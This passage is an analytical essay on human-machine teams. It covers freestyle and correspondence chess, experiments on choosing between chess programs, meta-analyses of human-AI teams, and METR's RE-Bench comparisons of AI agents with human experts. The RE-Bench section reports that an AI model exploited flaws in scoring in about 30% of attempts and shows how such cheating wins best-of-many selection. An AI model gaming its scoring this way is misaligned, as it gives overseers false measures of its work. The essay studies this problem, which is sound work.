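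The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched his analysing engine's choice. The engine was Stockfish 4. But the teams did not quite break even when he ranked the performances by average error, which is how much worse the moves were on average than Stockfish's choices.

Regan's explanation for the second result is that half of the engine performances came from CEGT, a group of testers who run long matches between engines. CEGT engines had a lower average error than those in other computer tournaments, and they had more time. A CEGT engine had 180 minutes for 60 moves, while a freestyle team had 75 to 120. By this measure, adding a human helped roughly as much as giving the engine 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. Even that may overstate the human contribution, since the CEGT engines ran on a single processor core and freestyle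 teams often had several computers.

The extra time doesn't explain why the two measures disagree, but a later paper, *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014), suggests a reason. It found that centaurs steered their games into more forcing positions, where only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. Any strong player is likely to find that move, so agreement with the engine goes up without any increase in skill.

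As an invented example, suppose a player matches the engine's move 90% of the time in forcing positions, and each miss loses half a pawn. In quiet positions, which have several good moves, the player matches the engine only 50% of the time, but each miss loses just 0.04 pawns. The average error is then 0.05 pawns in forcing positions and 0.02 in quiet ones. A team that seeks out forcing positions will therefore match the engine more often but have a larger average error, even if it plays each kind of position as well as before.

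Regan and colleagues corrected for this by estimating ratings with a model that takes the difficulty of each position into account. They compared three PAL/CSS finals with games between seven of the strongest engines of 2007–08, and with a 2013 engine tournament. They also calculated how often a player rated 3050 should match the analysing engine in each set of positions:

| | Centaurs, 2007–08 | Engines, 2007–08 | Engines, 2013 |
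|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating, all moves | 3106 | 2985 | 3083 |
| Estimated rating, up to move 60 | 3112 | 3056 | 3096 |
| Expected matches for a 3050 player, all moves | 65.0% | 59.5% | 57.1% |
| Expected matches for a 3050 player, up to move 60 | 65.7% | 62.2% | 58.9% |

The centaurs' lead over the engines of their own time falls from 121 points to 56 when only the first 60 moves of each game are compared. The engines played many more long games, and their late moves lowered their rating. The 56-point lead is probably real, with a margin of error of about 43, but better hardware could account for much of it. A typical good freestyle computer of 2007–08 had four cores, which gave a team perhaps twice as much computing per move as a CEGT engine, even after allowing for the shorter clock. By 2013, engines alone were about level with the earlier centaurs.

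The choice of analysing engine can also bias these results. Regan's first freestyle study, from 2010, used Rybka 3, and many PAL/CSS teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. A team that simply followed its engine would tend to agree with a newer version of the same program, whether or not the moves were good. Regan repeated the study with Stockfish 4 to address this, since only an ancestor of Stockfish existed in 2005–2008. The table's estimated ratings come from Rybka 3, however, so this bias may have raised the centaurs' figures.

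Another bias works against the humans, because an analysing engine counts a move as an error if its own search doesn't show that the move is good. Regan's engine rarely took more than 20 seconds per move on one core, so if a human overruled the engines and was right, the analysis could easily have marked the team down. Regan argues that a weaker analyser can still compare overall quality, just as you can compare how many particles are in two lakes using a net that most of them slip through. This argument works for averages over thousands of moves, but it is less reassuring if the human contribution came from a few unusual moves per game.

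### Freestyle chess after the engines improved

The next large event, the Freestyle Battle of 2014, included direct games between centaurs and engines. Thirty players competed over 29 rounds for $20,000 in prizes, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Each could play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 rounds, centaurs had scored 53.5–42.5 against engines, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses, according to *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014).

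That score corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 43. The centaurs also had White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. If both sides had played White equally often, the lead would have been about 30 points. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting a good opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening.

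More computing power seemed to partly substitute for a human player. The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on machines with 16 or 20 cores per processor, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses. They scored 58% against all the other engines. However, these samples are small, and Cryptic may simply have been a better program.

Nickel also described how a human partner slows an engine down. An engine playing alone makes its prepared opening moves immediately and gains 15 seconds for each, so 20 such moves add five minutes to its clock. It also analyses without interruption during the opponent's turn. A human has to operate the programs, compare their output and enter each move by hand.

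A rough calculation shows how quickly lost engine time can use up a small advantage. At 90+15, a 60-move game allows about 105 seconds per move. If the human's work leaves the engine idle for 35 seconds per move, the engine loses a third of its time, or 0.6 of a doubling. At 50 points per doubling, it loses about 29 points, so the human's choices would have to add about 60 points to produce a net lead of 30. The real loss was probably smaller, because engines usually keep running while people read. At blitz speeds, 35 seconds of human work per move would be impossible.

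Players also lost points through human error. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists 15 of the tournament's 435 games that were affected by something other than normal play. In seven of them, a player clicked on the wrong square or entered the wrong move, which can lose a game against an opponent of any strength. Two involved engine bugs.

A centaur team, led by Anson Williams, still won the tournament by a point, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Williams's own chess rating was about 1600, according to a reader's comment on a later ChessBase article, which again supports Kasparov's view that chess skill mattered less than skill with engines. But in a preliminary analysis of the tournament, Regan and colleagues found that humans still made the games more forcing without clearly improving on the play of engines alone.

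By 2017 there was little measurable difference between engines and centaurs. The server that hosted the 2014 event held another $20,000 tournament, and Molina posted results after 20 rounds in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. About 89% of the games were draws. Zor, which the server listed as an engine, shared the lead with 11.5 points, and several centaurs were half a point behind. The server's labels are doubtful, since Molina found eight cases where they didn't match how an entrant had played.

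The participants disagreed about the cause of the remaining wins. Thomas Zipproth, who maintains a large computer-generated opening library called Cerebellum, wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that most wins came from errors in prepared openings or against a small group of weak entrants. Another participant, who played as a centaur, credited his two wins to his own opening analysis and to choosing aggressive moves at critical points. Molina replied that both wins owed a lot to his opponents' poor opening moves. Molina agreed that a centaur played better than an engine, but thought the difference was so small that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength".

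### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, a human can spend time on a move with almost no loss of playing strength. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. If a player spends an hour directing an engine that could otherwise have run for the whole day, the loss is about 3 rating points by the calculation above. If people still have something to add to an engine, their contribution should be visible in correspondence chess.

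In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), former US correspondence champion Wolff Morrow describes how he works with an engine. He looks at its suggested plans, plays the moves out and judges the resulting positions. Then he has the engine examine his own ideas, along with moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. His notes list pawn moves, knight moves and so on separately so that he doesn't skip a type of move. He doesn't always pick the move the engine rates highest. He thinks a player who merely copies a powerful engine can reach a fairly decent rating but not the top.

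Morrow was ranked ninth in the United States and still used the computer he had bought in 2008. This only weakly suggests that success depended on more than hardware, because a slow computer is a much smaller handicap when it has days to run. If a new computer is eight times as fast, the old one can do overnight what the new one does in an hour.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples from his own games. In one, the engines of the time preferred a line that left White a pawn up in an endgame that Black could easily draw. Edwards played a different rook move, which led to an endgame he could win, but the win was too many moves away for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion after preparing a bishop move that seems to lose a piece. The reason it works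 becomes clear only four moves later. A month after that game, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

Edwards's third example is from the world championship final. Against Sergey Osipov, he wanted to force Black to push a pawn all the way up the board, after which White's rooks could break through. He needed 37 moves to force the pawn far enough for the next step. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

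These are all selected examples from a player who believes that human planning matters. Nobody tested whether an engine of the time, left running for several days, would have found the same moves. More time may well not have been enough for the endgame and the long pawn plan, because the engine would have had to look dozens of moves ahead.

The opposing argument appears in the forum thread *Purpose of correspondence chess in modern era* (2021). One participant divided players into those who run an expensive computer until it selects unbeatable moves and those who do anything else. In this participant's view, the second group can keep playing only until its opponents join the first group, and the computers keep getting cheaper. Earlier in the thread, another participant had argued that an engine is enough for a good chance of a draw, but winning takes more thorough analysis by players who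 know both computers and opening theory well.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. If the aim is to avoid losing, the first argument seems right. Morrow himself told Nastasio in 2018 that players had effectively solved various openings, and he expected that a cautious player could soon build a set of openings and never lose. He was less reliable about engines. He doubted that AlphaZero would reach the semi-finals of the leading engine tournament, and thought programs like Leela couldn't catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards said that Leela and Stockfish 16 had changed correspondence chess completely.

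### What the draws can show

Winning scores in correspondence chess have fallen sharply. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more. Edwards later won the 32nd world championship with only two more. One of his two wins there came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other reportedly came from a withdrawal. Edwards says strong events now regularly end without a single win.

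Draws became more common in freestyle chess as well. In 2014, 72.5% of the games between two centaurs were draws, and in 2017 about 89% of all games were.

These figures show that human direction now rarely changes the result, though it may still improve the moves. If both sides already play well enough to draw, a better move doesn't change the result. Similarly, extra thinking time adds few rating points when top engines play each other from balanced positions.

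Suppose that an engine that a human directs well plays an engine that runs alone, and that 95% of their games are draws. If the directed engine wins four out of every five of the rest, it scores 51.5%, a lead of only 10 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 240. Telling a score of 51.5% from an even one would take more than 200 games. No correspondence tournament gives one player nearly that many, and the opponents are other centaurs, not engines that run alone.

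A better test would put a strong correspondence player with an engine against the same engine on the same hardware, operated by someone who only enters its moves. The two players could start from unbalanced openings and play each one as White and as Black, as engine testers do. Without such a test, the evidence is little more than the players' own accounts and the rare wins.

### Choosing where to search

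After engines became stronger than people, humans in these formats seem to have contributed mostly by telling the engines which lines to analyze. Nickel describes a game from the 2014 tournament that illustrates this. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could either trade queens and rooks or continue his attack with a queen check. Several engines rated the check as a draw or gave it a low value. Günes thought for three and a half minutes, trusted them and traded. The check would have won, but the trade led to an even endgame.

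The winning line includes a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. In later tests from the original position, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate the check even slightly above other moves. But once a person had entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute, and half a minute later it evaluated Black as clearly winning. Someone with a hunch about the check could therefore have found the win in the time Günes spent, without needing to calculate it themselves.

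The same game also shows that other programs can replace the hunch. Rybka 4, by then an old engine, found the win in five minutes, and Komodo took seven. Fuller noticed the strength of the check during the game because Komodo was analysing it on his computer. A team with several engines could have found the win by consulting all of them.

This kind of help matters less when the engine would soon have considered the right moves anyway. Faster hardware and better search let engines find more of the good moves, and neural networks have improved their judgement of positions whose outcome lies too far ahead to calculate. Useful human corrections therefore become rarer, but human errors don't decline as fast. If people used to find five useful corrections for every wrong click and now find only one, they have lost much of their advantage, even if they analyse as well as ever.

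The results of earlier guided searches are also available to everyone. Edwards lists databases that record millions of games, the opening analysis of other users and perfect play in endgames with up to seven pieces. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Zipproth says he improved the Cerebellum library by adding lost games and analysing their critical lines. By about 2016 he had found that this could solve nearly every difficult position, except some blocked positions and misjudged endgames. An engine can follow such a library automatically, so the person who chose what to analyse contributes through work done long before the game and doesn't need to be there.

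The economist Tyler Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over* used freestyle chess as a model for how people would work with machines. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who disagreed and predicted that no combination of a human and a machine would stay useful for more than ten years before the human became a liability. A commenter objected that one can't generalise from a game with limited options and complete information to all human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess either.

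Human players improved on the play of chess engines for somewhat more than ten years. A human partner was clearly valuable in 1998 and probably still helped in 2008, but by 2017 experienced participants considered the difference negligible. Correspondence players may have kept a small advantage for longer because they had days to consider their moves.

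## Who should decide when human and machine disagree

In freestyle chess, the human had the final say even after engines had become much stronger than humans. We can't judge from the tournaments whether that was a good arrangement, because the same people suggested moves, ran the programs and chose which move to play. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) separated these jobs in *Modeling the Centaur* by building teams entirely out of chess programs and changing only the part that chose the move.

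### Choosing between Maia and Leela

Each team paired two chess programs, Maia and Leela, neither of which searched ahead. Maia learned to predict human moves from a large collection of human games, and the version used here imitates players rated about 1900. For the first experiment, Shoresh and Loewenstein picked a Leela network about as strong as Maia. When both programs recommended the same move, the team played it. Otherwise a third program, the chooser, picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish that looked only one half-move ahead.

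The researchers tried three main kinds of chooser. The expert was a newer version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and took the one it rated higher. The trained chooser was a neural network that saw the position but not the recommended moves. It learned from the results of practice games which partner to trust in which positions. The approximate oracle played out one game from each recommended move against a copy of the actual opponent, then chose the move that led to the better result, something no real chooser could do during a game.

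| Who picks the move | Score | Elo points above Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Expert, looking one half-move ahead | 0.48 | 55 |
| Expert, at its best search depth | 0.50 | 71 |
| Trained chooser | 0.54 | 101 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 | 311 |

The expert was by far the best player involved. If it had searched 15 half-moves ahead and played its own moves, it would have scored 0.94 against this opponent, about 555 points above Maia. As a chooser, it added at most 71 points, and deeper search barely helped.

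Some of this loss is unavoidable. If Maia and Leela both miss the best move, the expert has to pick one of their mistakes, and if they choose the same blunder, the expert can't prevent it.

The expert also misjudges the moves it can choose. It rates each one by how well the game would go if it played the rest itself, but Maia and Leela will supply the later moves. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time with perfect play afterwards, but this team finds the right follow-up only 30% of the time and otherwise wins just 20%. The team would then win 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of the time. A simpler move that wins 60% of the time whoever plays on would be better for the team, but the expert picks the first one. Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the "curse of knowledge". The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

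The oracle's score shows that the same two partners could have done much better, but 0.80 isn't a realistic target. The oracle had advance access to the opponent's replies, so some of its advantage came from predicting Stockfish rather than from choosing when to trust Maia. The trained chooser may also have learned some patterns in the opponent's play, since it was trained against the same program.

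It is hard to say what the trained chooser learned. Its network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to attacked pieces than to safe ones, but no special weight to the moves Maia or Leela recommended. It apparently learned some chess without becoming an expert itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein also looked for a simple rule behind its choices, using 15 features of the position, such as the number of pieces left and the king's freedom to move. No single feature explained much, and a chooser based on a weighted sum of them picked the same partner every time. Tests from 1982 had suggested that machines were better at tactics and people at judging positions, but a rule of that kind no longer worked.

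These results fit the 2005 freestyle victory of two amateurs who knew their engines well. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), whom Shoresh and Loewenstein cite, found no relation between people's performance in ordinary tournaments and their performance as centaurs.

### When one partner is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks. They strengthened the opponent as well, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. In the team whose members were closest in strength, the expert and the trained chooser both still beat Leela alone, and this time the expert did better than the trained chooser. Neither beat Leela alone in the other two teams. The oracle beat Leela alone in all three.

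In these teams the oracle seldom chose Maia's move, so Maia's useful contributions were probably few but important. Such rare contributions are hard to exploit. Suppose the weaker partner has the better move in 2 of every 100 disagreements. A chooser that recognises 90% of these cases, but wrongly sides with the weaker partner in 5% of the others, will overrule the stronger partner about seven times and be right less than twice. This does more harm than good unless each correct overruling gains nearly three times as much as each wrong one loses.

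A team like this should usually let the stronger partner decide. But human centaurs could also have the engines analyse both moves further before choosing. The experiment involved no people, and Maia imitates only the moves people make, not how well they know their own limits.

### Engines that weaker partners can follow

Another approach is to change the stronger partner so that the weaker one can cope with its decisions. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested engines built to do this in two team formats. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", which people also play for fun, the stronger partner (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weaker one (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said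 that as the brain he often makes a worse choice because it suits his partner better.

The weaker partner on both sides was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100 on Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The opposing team's stronger partner was Leela, at a level of about 3050. Hamade and colleagues tried three engines in Leela's place on the other team:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's network, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
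- The expector engine uses models of the players to work out the average result of each choice. In the tag-team format it looks two half-moves ahead and allows for every combination of coin flips.
- The attuned engine is Leela after extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia, with a separate version for each format.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
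|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (other version) |

All three engines beat Leela in both formats, although Leela easily beats them in ordinary chess. The tag-team expector is about 315 points weaker than Leela on its own, but its team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's. Being weaker isn't enough to make an engine a good partner. With a second Maia in the stronger role, the team scored only 7.5% in tag team and 27.5% in hand and brain.

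In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21.

But much of this difference came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A version of the expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%, a gain of about 50 Elo points. The second figure is more relevant to anyone who wants an AI system to assist people. In hand and brain, the tree engine even made its partner's moves slightly worse than they would have been without guidance, and won because its opponents made bigger mistakes.

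The engines also had to be matched to their partners. When a Maia rated 1900 replaced the one rated 1100, the expector's tag-team score fell to 53%, and the attuned engine's score in hand and brain fell to 37.5%. With a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the original partner but very different in style, both engines scored 44%. The expector did better with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, with a median score of 53.3% and a clear lead with 18 of them. Hamade and colleagues did not test any of the engines with real people.

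A similar idea has worked outside chess. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes an AI system with specialised parts, each less accurate on its own than a standard model. Human teams made decisions up to 9% more accurately with this system than with the standard model.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

In most work with AI, the machine still advises and the human decides, as in the freestyle arrangement. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so a g of 0.5 means half a standard deviation better.

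The teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but on average they did not achieve synergy. They did worse than whichever member was better alone:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |

The figure for creating content is based on 34 results, and the true value could easily be zero. The difference between the second and third rows is much clearer. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

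One of the experiments used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

If the errors were independent, at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Someone who always chose correctly between them would then have beaten the better of the two by 15 percentage points on the reviews and 14 on the birds. The participants scored 4 points below the better of the two on the reviews and 9 points above on the birds.

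The overall loss is clearer in some data than in others. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in newer experiments, all with generative AI. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by a g of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of their better member by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The margins of error are too wide to say that the loss has grown since 2024.

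AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. A model from a different company checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones, and found no wrong figures. A larger concern is that many of the AI systems studied are probably weaker than current ones, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear. If better AI widens the gap between people and AI, the loss from letting people overrule it could be larger now.

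Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense, because with a good division of labour nobody has to judge every disagreement. The best division will change as machines improve. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that studies should always report how strong each partner is and who has the authority to decide.

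Another option is to keep the judgements independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person settles any disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, this is a majority vote of three. If each voter is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 90% of the time. But with the accuracies from the hotel-review experiment, it would be right only 66% of the time, which is still worse than the AI alone. Independent votes work best when the voters are about equally good and make different mistakes, as seems to be the case in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than doctors or AI models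 alone.

Agreement between several AI systems can also help people decide. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answering questions could switch to an AI's answer. They switched more readily, and were more accurate, when the AIs agreed. When the AIs disagreed, the teams more often wrongly kept their own answer.

### What a human minute is worth

These experiments mostly ask whether people should take part at all, but someone organising the work also has to decide how much of their time to use. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose testing people and AI on tasks together instead of testing AI alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case. The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the team's performance as

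Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's budget of tokens or computing power and L is the number of minutes of human time. The human alone scores f(0, L) and the AI alone scores f(K, 0). The marginal value of a human minute, ∂f/∂L, is how much the result improves when the person spends one more minute and the AI's budget stays the same.

Chess illustrates how quickly the value of an extra minute can fall. People facing Leela at rook odds gain roughly 130 Elo points each time their thinking time doubles, so going from 5 minutes to 6 adds about 34 points, while going from 120 to 121 adds less than 2. With an AI partner, the value also depends on what the AI would have done alone. An extra minute adds nothing if the person only confirms a correct answer, and it does harm if the person overrules one or holds up the work.

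A person supervising several AI systems should spend the next minute where it will improve the result most. This isn't necessarily on the system with the worst results, because the person may be unable to improve them.

The average value of a minute of work is easy to confuse with the marginal value, which is what one more minute adds. *CentaurEval* (2025) reports results for programming tasks designed so that AI alone would nearly always fail. Software developers working alone solved 20% of them, taking about 49 minutes on average. The AI alone took less than 4 minutes and solved none. Together they solved 30% in about 43 minutes, or 0.7 percentage points per minute of the team's time. This average doesn't show what the last minute added. The developers may have made most of their contribution in the first ten minutes by explaining the problem, or they may have needed the whole time.

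The comparison also changes K and L together, since the team used more than four times as many tokens as the AI alone. To find the marginal value of human time, an experimenter would have to fix the token budget and give different groups, say, 5, 20 and 60 minutes of it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring what an extra hour of human labour adds and tracking how that changes as new models come out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that if results keep improving as spending rises, evaluators should report the rate of improvement as well as the score at a fixed budget. The Stanford group says its evaluations are still in preparation.

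### Advisers who may be lying

In all of these teams, the partners were trying to help. *Deception Chess* was an informal experiment, begun in 2023, to see whether a weak player could benefit from expert advice when some of the experts were lying. The organiser meant it to model people who depend on advice from AI systems they can't trust.

A player faces a chess program that is normally too strong for them and gets advice from three better players. One adviser tries to help and the other two try to make the player lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The advisers can argue for their moves but can't use computers, and the player makes the final choice.

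In the first game, the participants' ratings ranged from roughly 800–900 to 1500–1600, and the organiser put the opposing program at 1200–1300. The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed. The player won despite being rated about 400 points below the program. Without help, the player's expected score would have been about 9%, so the advice probably made a difference, although the program also played some very bad moves.

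The player still misjudged the advisers, giving a 70% chance that one of the liars was honest. That liar had planned to give good advice at first and betray the player later, but the program collapsed too soon. At one point, the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and the liar invented a warning that the queen would get trapped. The player believed the liar, and later analysis showed that the danger was real. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a good pawn move that gave up material for a winning endgame, but the player rejected it because it looked suspicious.

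The player concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves. The player also treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move. This worked because the liars often recommended good moves to gain trust, but better-coordinated liars could have exploited it.

The second game went worse. The player was new to chess and had trouble with the notation, while the advisers were rated about 1900 on the website Chess.com. The game again had a three-hour limit and took a little over two hours. The player made the decisive mistake when, worried about running out of time, they quickly captured a rook on a liar's advice while the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. The player lost, and had not realised that there were two liars.

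Both games allowed about four minutes per move, more than a typical tournament game does, but the player had to spend that time listening to three people argue. The time pressure may not have been a flaw in the experiment, since people who depend on experts are often short of time too.

The organiser ran only these two games. The player, the opponent and the advisers all changed between them, so we can't tell whether the second player lost because of inexperience, lack of time or more skilful lying. Neither player played comparison games without advice or with three honest advisers. One commenter suggested giving all five roles to language models with access to engines of different strengths, which would make it possible to play hundreds of games, including those comparisons.

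## AI agents and human experts on timed research and programming tasks

Evaluators can give a human expert and an AI agent built on a language model the same research or programming task and the same number of hours. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better than the experts when time was short, but the experts did better when it was long, just as a slower player can overtake a faster one when both get more time in a game.

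### RE-Bench

In one RE-Bench task, the participant has to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another starts with a damaged language model, and the participant has to restore as much of its original performance as possible. A third asks for the best size and training length for a large model, using only much smaller experiments. None of these tasks has a natural end, because a participant can always look for a further improvement. METR therefore scored each result against two fixed points:

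score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

A score of 0 means no improvement on the code the participant received, and 1 means matching a strong solution that METR had prepared. Participants could score more than 1.

The human side consisted of 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. In 82% of the attempts they improved on the starting solution, and in 24% they matched or beat the reference. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, two of the best models of the time. Either side could divide its total time among several attempts, and only the best one counted:

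| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents scored 4 times as high as experts |
| 8 hours | Experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | Experts scored twice as high as agents |

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour row compares the agents with the best of four experts' attempts. The two-hour row shows the experts' progress a quarter of the way through, when they were still reading the code and setting up experiments and had no reason to rush out an early result. Experts with a two-hour deadline would probably have done better, so the fourfold lead likely overstates the agents' advantage.

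The agents' score relative to the experts' fell by a factor of slightly more than four between 2 and 8 hours, and by slightly less than two between 8 and 32 hours. Up to 8 hours, each expert built on their own earlier work. Beyond that, human scores improved only because more people attempted the tasks, whereas the agents had relied on repeated attempts throughout. This probably explains part of why the experts' relative gains slowed after 8 hours.

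The agents generated and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Eight hours of agent work cost about $123 in tokens, while METR paid its experts about $1,855 per attempt, enough to buy about 120 hours of agent work. The experts were only slightly ahead when each side had eight hours, so the agents would probably have won at equal cost. This comparison excludes the graphics processors, which both sides needed and which would have cost more for 120 hours than for eight.

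### Keeping the best of many attempts

The agents did so well on short budgets partly because METR restarted them often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 30-minute attempts, each starting from the original code. That allows 4 attempts in two hours, 16 in eight hours, and 64 in 32 hours.

If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 4 attempts is on average 1.03σ above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77σ above, and the best of 64 is 2.34σ above. Going from 1 attempt to 4 therefore adds about one standard deviation, but going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.57. The agent also learns nothing from one attempt to the next, whereas an expert six hours into a task knows what failed earlier.

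Another advantage of restarting is that the attempts can run at the same time, so someone with enough computers could finish all 64 in half an hour. RE-Bench's time budgets therefore measure total work rather than the wait for a result.

All of this depends on a score that identifies the best attempt. RE-Bench has one, and in nearly all the tasks participants could check their score as they worked. If the score is only an imperfect guide to quality, and both follow bell curves, the average gain in quality from choosing among n attempts is

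gain = cₙ × σ × ρ

where σ is now the spread in true quality, cₙ is the multiplier above (1.03 for 4 attempts), and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, keeping the best of 64 attempts gains 1.17σ, which is less than a perfect score would gain from 6 attempts.

Cheating is a worse problem than noise. If cheating raises the score, more attempts make the selected result worse. Suppose an agent fools the scoring program in 2% of its attempts and those attempts always score highest. The chance that the winning attempt is a cheat is 8% with 4 attempts and 73% with 64. The real rate can be much higher than 2%. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited flaws in the scoring or the task in about 30% of its RE-Bench attempts, mostly on a few of the tasks.

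### How far agents have come since 2024

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The second estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR's test had too few tasks that were still hard for the model.

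In November 2026, METR released a new version with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Press coverage summarised by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months. About seven months passed between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the two figures are consistent, even though they come from different sets of tasks.

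Half of RE-Bench's pattern, how soon people catch up with agents, has therefore probably changed. In 2024 an agent ran out of useful things to do after a few hours at most, and people caught up when a task lasted about eight hours. A model that can complete many week-long tasks should stay ahead for longer. But a time horizon doesn't show exactly when people would now overtake it, because the model either passes or fails each task, and nobody measures how much its work would improve with another day.

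The newest models also do better on tasks similar to those in RE-Bench. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at work with a checkable result. Much of the evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a task to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

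Programming contests also compare AI agents with humans under a time limit, and here the humans are the best in the world at the task. The Japanese company AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which everyone works on the same optimisation problem, such as planning deliveries, with no known perfect solution. A program's score depends on how good its solutions are, so competitors can keep improving their programs until time runs out.

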